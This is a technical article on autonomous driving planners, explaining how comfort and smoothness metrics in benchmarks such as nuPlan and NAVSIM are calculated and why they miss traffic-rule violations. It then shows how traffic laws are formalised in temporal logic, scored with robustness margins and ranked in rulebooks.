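# Smooth trajectories that break traffic rules: why motion tests miss rule violations by autonomous driving planners

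## How a driving planner works and how the smoothness of its output is checked

The planner of a self-driving car is the software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. Suppose a planner takes a car straight across a junction at a steady 50 km/h while the signal is red. A comfort test checks for hard braking, sharp turning and jolts by measuring acceleration, turning rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). All three are zero here, and the test does not check the signal, so the trajectory passes.

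NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, includes a baseline that holds the car's current speed and heading. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) removed the scenes in which driving straight on was good enough and scored the baseline on the rest. The baseline got 100 out of 100 for comfort but 22.4 overall, and it left the drivable area in about two scenes out of five.

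### From sensors to a trajectory

Most driving systems divide the work into stages. Perception turns camera images and laser scans into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go. The planner combines these with a route and outputs a trajectory, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes this chain as the common design and contrasts it with newer systems that train one network for all the stages. It also presents nuPlan, a simulator plus 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Several later benchmarks took their comfort test from nuPlan.

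The trajectory is a short table of positions and headings, each with a time. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) write each row as (x, y, θ), where x is the distance forward, y the distance sideways and θ the heading, all measured from where the car is now. NAVSIM plans cover four seconds, often as eight rows half a second apart, while nuPlan plans cover eight seconds. The table doesn't need to include speed, which can be calculated from the distance and time between points.

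Planners differ in how they produce a trajectory. An optimising planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost, which is a sum of penalties for things like jerk, distance from the lane centre and closeness to other cars. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that it is hard to write a cost that produces human-like driving, and that teams put enormous effort into tuning it. A traffic rule affects such a planner only if an engineer has added a cost term or a constraint for it.

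Other planners follow hand-written rules, meaning formulas for behaviour rather than traffic law. The standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which follows the lane centre and sets the car's acceleration from its speed v, its desired speed v₀, the gap s to whatever is ahead and the closing speed Δv:

dv/dt = a₀ · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²), where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a₀b))

*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual settings as a₀ = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s², a time gap T of 1.5 s and a minimum distance s₀ of 1 m. On an empty road at the desired speed, the bracket comes to 1 − 1 − 0, so the car holds its speed. The formula has no term for traffic lights, so programmers make the car stop at a red one by placing an imaginary stationary obstacle at the junction. A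 car travelling at its desired speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) brakes at 1 m/s² when that obstacle is 78 m ahead. If perception misses the red light, no obstacle appears, and the formula produces the same smooth motion as in the opening case.

A learned planner contains no such formula. In imitation learning, engineers train a neural network on recorded scenes so that its output comes close to the trajectory the human driver took. Nobody writes a rule about red lights into the network, so if it stops at them, it does so because the drivers in the recordings did.

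Many planners now generate a set of candidate trajectories and choose the one with the best score. PDM-Closed, a mostly rule-based planner at the core of the winning entry in the 2023 nuPlan competition, combines three sideways offsets with five target speeds to produce 15 candidates. It simulates each for four seconds, scores them for collisions, road boundaries, direction of travel, progress and comfort, and outputs the best. If the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner outputs an emergency brake instead. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers*, uses neural networks to generate and score its candidates. On the NAVSIM benchmark, it scores 93.1, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.8 for the human drivers, so rule-based planners no longer lead, at least on this benchmark.

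### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test never lets the plan move the car. The simulator replays the human's drive, collects the planner's output at each moment, and compares it with where the human actually went. The usual measure is displacement error. If the plan puts the car at points p₁ … p_N and the human was at q₁ … q_N, then

ADE = (1/N) · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| and FDE = |p_N − q_N|

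that is, the average distance and the distance at the last step. Take the red light again, and suppose the recorded driver braked for it at 3 m/s². A plan that holds its speed is 1.5 m ahead of the driver after one second, 6 m after two and 13.5 m after three, which gives an ADE of 7.0 m and an FDE of 13.5 m. The error is large, but it would be just as large if the driver had slowed down to look for a parking space. Displacement error measures the distance from one person's choice on one day.

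In a closed-loop test the plan does move the car. The simulator advances the car a short way along the trajectory and updates the scene, and the planner produces a new plan. Small mistakes can accumulate until the car is somewhere no human driver in the training data ever was. In tests by Karnchanachari and colleagues, UrbanDriver, a planner trained by imitation, scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.67 in closed loop with reactive traffic, while the IDM planner's score rose from 0.30 to 0.76. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues concluded that forecasting what a human would do and driving well are misaligned tasks that researchers should treat separately. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) gives another reason to distrust open-loop scores. It found that on nuScenes, an older dataset with mostly simple driving, models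 that receive the car's own speed rely chiefly on it and make little use of what the cameras show.

NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. A simulated car drives the whole four-second plan without replanning, while the surrounding traffic moves as recorded. This takes less computation than a full closed-loop simulation and still produces a motion to score.

### Deriving motion from timed positions

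A smoothness check accepts a trajectory if its accelerations, jerks, turning rates and similar quantities stay within set limits. All of these follow from the table of positions by repeated subtraction. With points pᵢ and headings ψᵢ at intervals of Δt:

- speed: vᵢ = |pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁| / Δt
- longitudinal acceleration: aᵢ = (vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ) / Δt
- longitudinal jerk: jᵢ = (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) / Δt
- yaw rate, the speed at which the heading turns: ωᵢ = (ψᵢ₊₁ − ψᵢ) / Δt
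- yaw acceleration: (ωᵢ₊₁ − ωᵢ) / Δt
- curvature, the heading change per metre travelled: κᵢ = ωᵢ / vᵢ
- lateral acceleration, the sideways push in a bend: vᵢωᵢ, or equivalently vᵢ²κᵢ

A car travelling at 10 m/s with a yaw rate of 0.2 rad/s follows a circle of 50 m radius, which is a curvature of 0.02 per metre. Its passengers feel a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s².

Each subtraction also magnifies noise. At ten samples a second, one point that is a centimetre out of place can add as much as 0.1 m/s to the speed, 2 m/s² to the acceleration and 30 m/s³ to the jerk. That much jerk is several times any comfort limit in use. Checkers therefore smooth the signal before they differentiate it, and the result of the check depends on how they smooth it.

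*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports four problems with how comfort is measured in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator that borrows nuPlan's comfort limits. A mismatch in sampling rate doubled every jerk value. The smoothing window was much shorter than nuPlan's, which let more noise through. The quantity labelled yaw acceleration was only a smoothed yaw rate. CARLA also reports turning in degrees, while the limits are in radians, so a gentle turn of 10 degrees per second (0.17 rad/s) counts as 10 against a limit of 0.95. Such differences in calculation make comfort scores from different benchmarks hard to compare, even where the published limits are identical.

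### Feasible, comfortable, consistent

Engineers use these quantities to judge whether a car can drive the trajectory, whether passengers would be comfortable, and whether each new plan is consistent with the previous one. These three questions are easy to confuse. The original benchmark paper, *NuPlan* (2021), grouped comfort and feasibility together and measured both by jerk, acceleration, steering rate and oscillation, treating a trajectory as feasible if these stayed within fixed limits.

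The usual test of feasibility is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, joins them by the wheelbase L, and assumes that they roll without sliding. With steering angle φ and acceleration a as inputs, the car moves according to

dx/dt = v cos ψ, dy/dt = v sin ψ, dψ/dt = (v/L) tan φ, dv/dt = a

The curvature of the path is then tan φ / L at any speed. A car with a 3 m wheelbase whose front wheels turn by at most 35 degrees cannot follow a circle with a radius under about 4.3 m. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, write the general form as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where the next state is a function f of the present state xₖ and the input uₖ. States and inputs must stay within admissible sets. A trajectory is feasible if some admissible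 sequence of inputs produces it.

The model accounts for geometry but not tyre grip, so it allows a car to drive that circle of 4.3 m radius at 20 m/s. This would require a lateral acceleration of 93 m/s², roughly ten times what tyres can hold on dry asphalt. A feasibility test should therefore also limit lateral acceleration.

nuPlan and NAVSIM do not actually reject infeasible plans. Karnchanachari and colleagues accept any sequence of poses, then have a controller steer a simulated bicycle-model car along it as closely as the car can manage, partly to stop competitors from cheating with impossible motions. The comfort test applies to the motion of that simulated car. This matters more than it may seem. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared a planner called ReCogDrive before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards high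 scores. The average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². In the simulated motion the peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20, because the controller had absorbed most of the difference. A jagged plan can thus earn a clean comfort score, and whoever reads that score should ask which of the two motions it describes.

Comfort is a narrower demand than feasibility, and its limits come from people rather than from physics. The nuPlan team set them from recorded human driving. Zhu and colleagues list the values as NAVSIM applies them, and Dauner and colleagues confirm in the NAVSIM supplement that these are nuPlan's own:

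| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Jerk, all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |

The comfort score is pass or fail. A single sample outside any limit sets it to zero, and a trajectory that barely stays within every limit scores the same as a gentle one.

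Other researchers use different limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, gives typical thresholds of 4 m/s³ for jerk and 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration, so a car that takes a bend at 4 m/s² passes in nuPlan but fails by the survey's threshold. *Shift & Drift* (2026) raised the longitudinal jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³ for crowded European streets because the default values would have penalised the human driver for driving reasonably.

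In NAVSIM, trajectories rarely exceed the comfort limits. Zhu and colleagues counted 410 comfort failures in 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 percent. The lateral acceleration check cannot fail, because the simulated car's lateral acceleration is always recorded as zero. Only the yaw limits therefore restrict cornering, and they allow a yaw rate just under 0.95 rad/s. At 13.9 m/s, that corresponds to a lateral acceleration of about 13 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver.

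Consistency is how well successive plans fit together. A planner issues a new trajectory several times a second, and the sequence can be jerky even when each trajectory is smooth. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code WAM*, give the example of a correction to the right that looks safe and efficient in isolation but makes the car sway if it is turning left at that moment. Lin and colleagues add that frequent replanning can make a car's behaviour unpredictable and confuse the people around it.

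### History Comfort and Extended Comfort

The second version of NAVSIM replaced the single comfort score with two terms that deal with these joins.

History Comfort joins the car's recorded recent motion to the simulated future and applies the nuPlan limits to the whole. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, specifies 1.5 seconds of past and 4 seconds of future at intervals of a tenth of a second, with the same acceleration limits of −4.05 and 2.40 m/s². Including the past makes a difference when a plan starts abruptly. If a car has been cruising and the simulated future begins with steady braking of 4 m/s², the future alone passes because its acceleration is constant and within the limit. Joined to the past, it contains a step from 0 to 4 m/s² within a tenth of a second, which is a jerk of 40 m/s³ before any smoothing.

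Extended Comfort compares two successive plans. The scorer simulates both, lines them up at the times they share, and for each of four quantities takes the root-mean-square difference between them:

√( (1/n) · Σ (z⁽¹⁾(tᵢ) − z⁽²⁾(tᵢ))² ) ≤ b

The bounds b are 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration, and the pair must meet all of them. These bounds are tight. If one plan cruises and the next brakes at 1 m/s² throughout, their accelerations differ by 1 m/s² and the pair fails, even though both plans would be comfortable for passengers. The score doesn't depend on why the plan changed, so a planner that starts braking because a signal has just changed can fail, while one that keeps going passes.

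Planners differ far more on Extended Comfort than on History Comfort. In *Drive-JEPA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that every planner they compared scores about 98 on History Comfort, while Extended Comfort scores range from 68 to 87. Their own planner's Extended Comfort score fell to 47.9 when they trained it to propose a wider variety of trajectories, presumably because it then switched between them more often. Extended Comfort rose to 84.8 when they added a term to the selection score that favours candidates close to the previous plan. The fix is sensible, but it also favours candidates that repeat the previous plan's mistakes.

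### What the checks catch, and a lawful stop that fails

These tests work well for defects in the motion itself. If a plan turns the car through 90 degrees in half a second at 10 m/s, the yaw rate is 3.1 rad/s and the lateral acceleration is 31 m/s², far beyond any limit. Oscillation shows up in the yaw acceleration. A heading that flips between +0.02 and −0.02 rad every tenth of a second has a yaw rate of only 0.4 rad/s, which is within the limit, but its yaw acceleration of 8 rad/s² is too high. A point that jumps a metre out of place between two samples adds 10 m/s to the apparent speed, which breaks the acceleration limit. These faults are common enough in learned planners, and in software generally, that industry tests for them routinely. The test-software company Foretellix documents such a checker in its *Kinematic Behavior Monitoring* pages. Engineers set thresholds for acceleration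 and jerk, and a breach raises a warning by default rather than an error. Autoware Foundation's *Planning Evaluator* includes stability measures that compute how far each trajectory has moved from the one before.

A warning is a sensible default because a trajectory can fail a comfort test and still be right. Suppose a car is travelling at 13.9 m/s when a child steps into the road 18 m ahead. The stopping distance is v²/(2a). Braking at 7 m/s², which is possible with good tyres on a dry road, stops the car in 13.8 m, about 4 m short of the child. Braking at nuPlan's limit of 4.05 m/s² takes 23.9 m, so the car reaches the child at 6.9 m/s, or 25 km/h.

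The jerk limit of 4.13 m/s³ lengthens the comfortable stop to about 30 m, because the brakes need about a second to build up to 4.05 m/s². Building up to 7 m/s² would take 1.7 seconds, and the car would by then have travelled 20 m and passed the point where the child is standing. These figures leave out any delay before the planner reacts. Any stop that halts the car before it reaches the child therefore breaks both the braking limit and the jerk limit, and scores zero for comfort.

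Bench2Drive consists largely of situations like this one. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (2026) notes that the correct response is often a hard brake or a sharp swerve, which by definition exceeds the comfort bounds, while a car that stalls at a junction gets the highest possible comfort score. The paper leaves the comfort score out of its main comparisons, even though its two planners rank second and fourth on it.

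## What it means for a trajectory to break a traffic rule

A traffic rule is a condition on a trajectory and a scene together. The scene is everything outside the trajectory that the rule may refer to, such as lanes, signs, signals and other road users, including how they change while the car drives. If τ is the trajectory, S the scene and φ the rule, a semantic rule violation occurs when

φ(τ, S) = false

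A rule checker is a program that determines whether a trajectory breaks a traffic rule. It needs information about the road, such as signals and signs, as well as the trajectory. Crossing a junction at a steady 50 km/h, for example, is a violation if the signal is red but ordinary driving if it is green. Even a check for speeding needs both inputs, because the trajectory gives the vehicle's speed but the limit comes from a sign.

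### Violations, collisions and bad manners

A trajectory can break a traffic rule without being bad in any other way, and one that follows the rules can still be uncomfortable or physically infeasible. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) train a planner with separate costs for collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. A trajectory can do badly on any one of these while doing well on the rest.

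A car can break a traffic rule without hitting anything, for example by crossing an empty junction on red. It can also be in a collision without breaking a rule, for example when another vehicle hits it from behind while it is waiting at the light.

A plan can also be lawful without being feasible. It might follow the centre of a lane round a bend of 10 m radius at 20 m/s, where the limit is 80 km/h. This obeys the lane and speed rules, but no tyres could hold the car on that path. Comfort doesn't determine lawfulness either, since the harsh emergency stop for a child in the road is lawful and the gentle, steady drive through a red light is not.

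Courtesy is harder to separate from law. A driver on a main road who never slows to let anyone out of a side street may be rude but breaks no rule. On a German motorway, however, a car may not move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from an access ramp. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues trace this duty to section 1(2) of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) and a legal commentary, though many drivers would call it politeness. Deciding whether something is a duty therefore requires checking legal sources, because intuition can be wrong.

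### From a legal sentence to a checkable condition

Traffic law is often imprecise because, as Maierhofer and colleagues explain, courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so a more exact version of the same law is usable.

Their method has four steps. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), apply it to junctions, and their stop-sign rule shows how it works:

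1. Collect the legal sources. For a stop sign these are two sections of the StVO and its entries for the sign and the line.
2. Restate the rule exactly, in ordinary language. Before entering the junction, the car must stand still in front of the stop line for at least a set time. Lawyers can check this sentence without reading any logic.
3. Define each phrase as something a program can compute. "In front of the line" means that the line is ahead of the car and less than 1 m away. "Standing still" means a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero. The set time is 3 seconds.
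4. Combine these definitions into a formula.

The researchers chose the numbers in the third step, and a different choice would change which drivers the checker flags.

### Signal temporal logic

The last step needs a notation for statements about time. Signal temporal logic (STL) starts from signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as the car's speed or its distance from a line. A predicate compares a signal with a number at one moment, for example "speed < 0.1 m/s". The usual connectives join predicates: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (if … then). Three further operators deal with time:

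- **always**, G φ: φ holds at every moment from now to the end.
- **eventually**, F φ: φ holds at some moment from now on.
- **until**, φ U ψ: ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment up to then.

An interval after the operator limits the time it covers, so F[0,3](speed < 0.1) means the car comes to a standstill within three seconds. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) takes "until" as basic and defines the other operators from it. "Eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" means that ¬φ never happens.

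Older work often used linear temporal logic, which has no durations and so cannot express a three-second stop. Metric temporal logic adds the intervals, and Maierhofer and Althoff's groups of co-authors write their rules in it. According to Lin and colleagues, STL differs only in that its basic statements must be numerical comparisons. There are also operators for the past. With O for "once", meaning that something held at some earlier moment, the stop-sign rule becomes

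G( passing the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ no working traffic light ⇒ O( G[0,3]( line less than 1 m ahead ∧ standing still ) ) )

Before the car passes the line, it must stop in front of it for three seconds.

**Lane keeping.** Let b be half the width of the lane, w half the width of the car and d the distance of the car's centre from the lane's centre. For a car that points along the lane,

G( solid line ⇒ b − w − |d| > 0 )

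The condition on the left is there because changing lanes is usually legal. When a car is at an angle to the lane, its corners stick out further than w. The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues therefore use the car's whole outline, and count the car as in a single lane if its outline touches no neighbouring lane.

**Stopping at a red light.** Let q be the distance from the front bumper to the stop line, positive while the car is short of it. Then

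G( (red ∧ q > 0) ⇒ ( (q > 0 U ¬red) ∨ G(q > 0) ) )

A car that is short of the line when the signal is red must stay short of it until the signal changes. The second half, G(q > 0), is needed because the light may stay red for the whole plan, which lasts only a few seconds. A car that was already over the line when the light turned red does not break the rule.

The full version by Maierhofer and colleagues treats left turns, right turns and driving straight on separately, because each may have its own signal. A separate rule covers right turns at a green-arrow sign. The full version also requires a car to stop for a yellow light if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a car needs about 24 m to stop, so it must stop if it is 30 m away when the light changes but may go on if it is 20 m away.

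**Yielding to a vehicle with priority.** This rule needs to compare the two cars' rights of way and then decide whether one has got in the other's way. For the comparison, Maierhofer and colleagues give each sign and turning direction a number. A car going straight on along a priority road has 5, a car at an unmarked approach 3, one at a give-way sign 2 and one at a stop sign 1. The higher number goes first. The rule is then

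G( other car has priority ⇒ ( G(not endangering it) ∨ own car not in the junction ) )

"Not endangering" has its own formula, which refers to the conflict area, the part of the junction where the two paths overlap:

( own car in area ⇒ ¬causes braking ∧ ¬F[0,1]( other in area ) ) ∧ ( other in area ⇒ ¬F[0,0.5]( own car in area ) )

The autonomous car counts as making another car brake if that car is at most 15 m behind it and slowing by 1 m/s² or more. Suppose the autonomous car is still in the conflict area when a car with priority is 10 m away from the area and travelling towards it at 14 m/s. The other car will arrive in 0.7 seconds, less than the required one second, so the autonomous car has broken the rule even if it clears the area in time and the other driver never brakes.

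### The rule margin

A true-or-false verdict doesn't show whether a car missed the line by a centimetre or a metre. The rule margin is a signed number for how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule, and it is negative when the trajectory breaks it. Temporal-logic papers call it robustness. For the condition x < c, Donzé and colleagues use c − x. The margins of longer formulas follow from their parts:

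- ¬φ: reverse the sign.
- φ ∧ ψ: take the smaller margin.
- φ ∨ ψ: take the larger margin.
- G φ: take the smallest margin over time.
- F φ: take the largest margin over time.
- φ U ψ: for each moment at which ψ might end the wait, take the smaller of ψ's margin then and φ's lowest margin up to then. The answer is the largest of these.

The implication φ ⇒ ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its margin is the larger of ψ's margin and the negative of φ's margin. A statement without a natural distance, such as "the signal is red", has a margin of plus or minus infinity.

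Take a car 1.80 m wide in a lane 3.50 m wide, so that w = 0.90 and b = 1.75. It drifts towards a solid line at a steady 0.3 m/s:

| Time | Offset d | Margin b − w − d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 m | 0.65 m |
| 1 s | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |
| 2 s | 0.80 m | 0.05 m |
| 3 s | 1.10 m | −0.25 m |

"Always" takes the smallest value, so the lane margin of the trajectory is −0.25 m. The car drifts with no sideways acceleration, and its side ends up 25 cm over the line. Lin and colleagues also compute a time-to-violation, the first time step at which the trajectory breaks the rule. In this table it is 3 s.

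Suppose a plan begins 4 m short of a stop line and comes to rest with the bumper 0.8 m past it, while the light stays red. The "until" part has a margin of minus infinity because the light never changes. The "always" part has a margin of −0.8 m, the lowest value of q. At the start of the plan, the left side of the implication has a margin of 4 m, so the whole implication gets the larger of −4 m and −0.8 m, which is −0.8 m. No later moment gives a lower value, so the margin for the whole plan is −0.8 m.

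Donzé and colleagues prove that a positive margin means the rule holds and a negative margin means it does not. A margin of zero leaves the question open. They also prove that the size of the margin shows how large the measurement error can be without changing the verdict. In the drift example, if the measured offset is wrong by less than 25 cm at every moment, the car still crossed the line.

The margin is an imperfect measure of how bad a violation is because it reflects only the worst moment. A car that drives at 50 km/h where the limit is 45 has a margin of −5 km/h whether it does so for one second or for ten. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess, which gives 5 for the one-second violation and 50 for the ten-second one.

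Margins for different rules also have different units, so comparing −0.25 m directly with −5 km/h makes little sense. Ye and colleagues divide each violation by a typical size for its rule before comparing them. They use positive numbers for violations rather than negative ones, so comparing papers requires checking the sign convention first.

### Vague words and missing cases

The law leaves open what counts as a "safe distance", so a formula for the rule can depend heavily on how the phrase is defined. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, use it as their example of a concept too vague to monitor directly. They first write the rule with the phrase left in place, then replace the phrase with an exact definition and verify that step with a proof assistant.

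The definition in the motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues is the gap that lets the car behind stop without a collision if the car in front brakes fully:

d = v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + v·t

Here v and a are the speed and braking strength of the car behind, v_f and a_f those of the car in front, and t is the reaction time. The paper sets a = 10 m/s², a_f = 10.5 m/s² and t = 0.3 s. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 m.

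In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) instead require a following gap of 2.5 seconds, or 75 m at the same speed. A car following at 40 m has a margin of +29 m under the earlier definition and −35 m under this one. Both are reasonable readings of "safe". The earlier definition suits a computer with fast brakes, while this one is closer to what driving instructors teach. Anyone who reports that a planner keeps a safe distance should say which definition they used.

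Translating a law into a formula can also change what it requires. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) formalizes Article 38 of China's traffic regulations, which covers traffic lights. The article allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car close to the line with nobody in its way to be moving within two time steps, so a driver who hesitates at a green light breaks it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the number of steps themselves, because the article gives none. Their red-light formula is too lenient. It requires a car going straight on to slow almost to a stop within three time steps but doesn't restrict where the car ends up, so a car that stops 0.8 m past the line can satisfy it.

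**Edging into a junction.** Maierhofer and colleagues assume in their junction rules that the car has a clear view. But a hedge or a parked van often hides the crossing traffic, so the driver has to creep forward to see. The yielding formula still works fairly well here, because a car that has entered the junction but stays out of the conflict area endangers nobody.

The stop-sign formula is stricter. It requires a full stop before the line, but many drivers stop further forward, where they can see. In recordings from two German junctions, about 90 percent of vehicles obeyed the rule. The rest mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just after it. Compliance among drivers who faced a stop sign must have been below 90 percent, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and the formula counts those vehicles as compliant.

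**Obeying a police officer against a signal.** The same paper leaves out police officers' gestures. They would be easy to add to the formula, by replacing "red" with "red and no officer waving the car through", but the new condition is hard to compute from camera images. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that people immediately understand officers' gestures, temporary lane layouts at roadworks and stopped school buses, but that programmers struggle to define them. They train a network to recognise some of these situations instead of writing formulas for them.

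A missing condition of this kind can make the checker report false violations or miss real ones. It would flag a car that obeys the officer by crossing on red and pass a car that ignores the officer by crossing on green.

### When rules conflict

Some exceptions can be written into a rule's formula. For example, the safe-distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. But writing every exception this way soon becomes unwieldy, and two rules sometimes conflict. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on Queensland's overtaking rules that resolves such cases by giving some rules priority over others.

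Rulebooks, developed by Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, generalize this idea. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a violation score of zero or more to an outcome, meaning the motion of every road user, including the car. The rulebook also ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. A rulebook excludes no outcome in advance, because the car must choose one even when every option is bad.

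Suppose a double-parked car blocks most of the lane and there is a solid line to its left. The paper works through much the same problem, with a stationary obstacle and four options:

| Option | Stays blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

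Suppose not getting blocked ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance between them but not ranked against each other. Then A is the worst option and C beats D, but this ordering leaves the choice between B and C open. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance and crosses the line if the order is reversed. The researchers saw both results when they ran their planner with each ranking. Crossing the line gives a negative lane margin under either ranking, but whether the planner has done something wrong depends on the ranking and on whether the law excuses the crossing.

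The ranking can have uncomfortable effects. In another experiment, the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it needs 12.9 m to stop, so it cannot avoid a crash. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives the car more room to slow down. If at-fault collisions rank as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

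A software team probably should not make that choice alone. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation should fix the most important rankings, especially those for safety and liability, and that manufacturers could decide the rest. Their own cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals. A year later, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules in the literature.

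### A catalogue of 25 rules

In July 2026 Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, published a complete catalogue along with a controller that plans by it. The catalogue has 25 rules on nine priority levels, numbered from 10 (highest) down to 0 with some numbers unused. These ten give an idea of its range:

| Level | Rule | Broken when |
|---|---|---|
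| 10 | Pedestrians and cyclists | closer than 0.63 m |
| 9 | Other vehicles | closer than 0.63 m |
| 8 | Stop sign | faster than 0.5 m/s within 5 m of it |
| 7 | Traffic light | faster than 1 m/s within 15 m of a red light |
| 3 | Speed limit | more than 0.8 m/s over |
| 3 | Following distance | gap under 2.5 s, or under 3.75 s to a collision |
| 2 | Route adherence | more than 4 m or 0.4 rad from the recorded drive |
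| 1 | Yield to priority | crossing traffic too close, given its speed |
| 1 | Jerk limit | above 5 m/s³ |
| 0 | Path tracking | more than 2.4 m from the recorded position |

Several of these rules are rougher than the temporal-logic versions. A car that brakes at a gentle 3 m/s² to stop exactly at a red light is still doing 9.5 m/s when it is 15 m away, so it breaks the traffic-light rule even though its approach is legal. The stop-sign rule doesn't account for whether the car has already stopped, so a driver who has stopped for three seconds breaks it by pulling away. The "once" operator solves this problem.

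The recorded human drivers nonetheless score 97.8 percent for traffic lights and 99.1 percent for stop signs. These scores are averages over every time step, including the many with no light or sign nearby. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their scores work for comparing two drivers in the same scenes, but that some thresholds would need recalibrating before the scores could be used as absolute measures.

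The priority levels are also debatable. Yielding to a vehicle with priority is at level 1, the same level as the jerk limit and six levels below traffic lights. Failing to give way can put a car in the path of fast crossing traffic, so most people would probably consider it much worse than a jolt to the passengers.

The paper calls route adherence and path tracking proxy rules. They measure how closely the car follows the recorded human's drive, which no law requires. The paper gives the example of an empty road with two lanes in the same direction. One car repeats the recorded drive in the first lane, and another makes the same movements in the second. The second car fails the proxy rules, but both cars score the same on every other rule.

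A replay of the human drive scores 100 percent on both proxies by construction, however well or badly the human drove. The proxies are not traffic rules under the definition at the start of this section, because they compare the trajectory with another trajectory and not with the scene. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. They class 16 of the remaining 23 rules as safety or regulatory rules. The other seven mostly concern smoothness, and two of those are placeholders that no trajectory can break.

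### The letter of the law or competent driving

Researchers disagree about whether a self-driving car should obey the law exactly or drive as competent people do. The two differ greatly in practice. When Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways, 63 percent kept the safe distance and 78 percent kept to the speed limits in the formula. Only 37 percent obeyed all the rules tested, even though the check used the short safe distance described above and the recordings lasted only seconds.

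Those who favour the letter of the law see such figures as a reason not to copy human drivers. Sun and colleagues call existing traffic laws the "gold standard" for road safety until someone writes laws specifically for self-driving cars. They add that running every red light would be unacceptable even if the car never hit anything. The law is also public, and anyone can check a trajectory against it, whereas "competent driving" has no agreed definition. Manufacturers also want to avoid liability for an accident that followed from a violation.

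Maierhofer and colleagues argue that a strictly lawful car need not hold up traffic, because computers react faster than people and can safely follow at shorter distances. This argument holds for a safe distance of 11 m at motorway speed, but it is much weaker for 75 m, because other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

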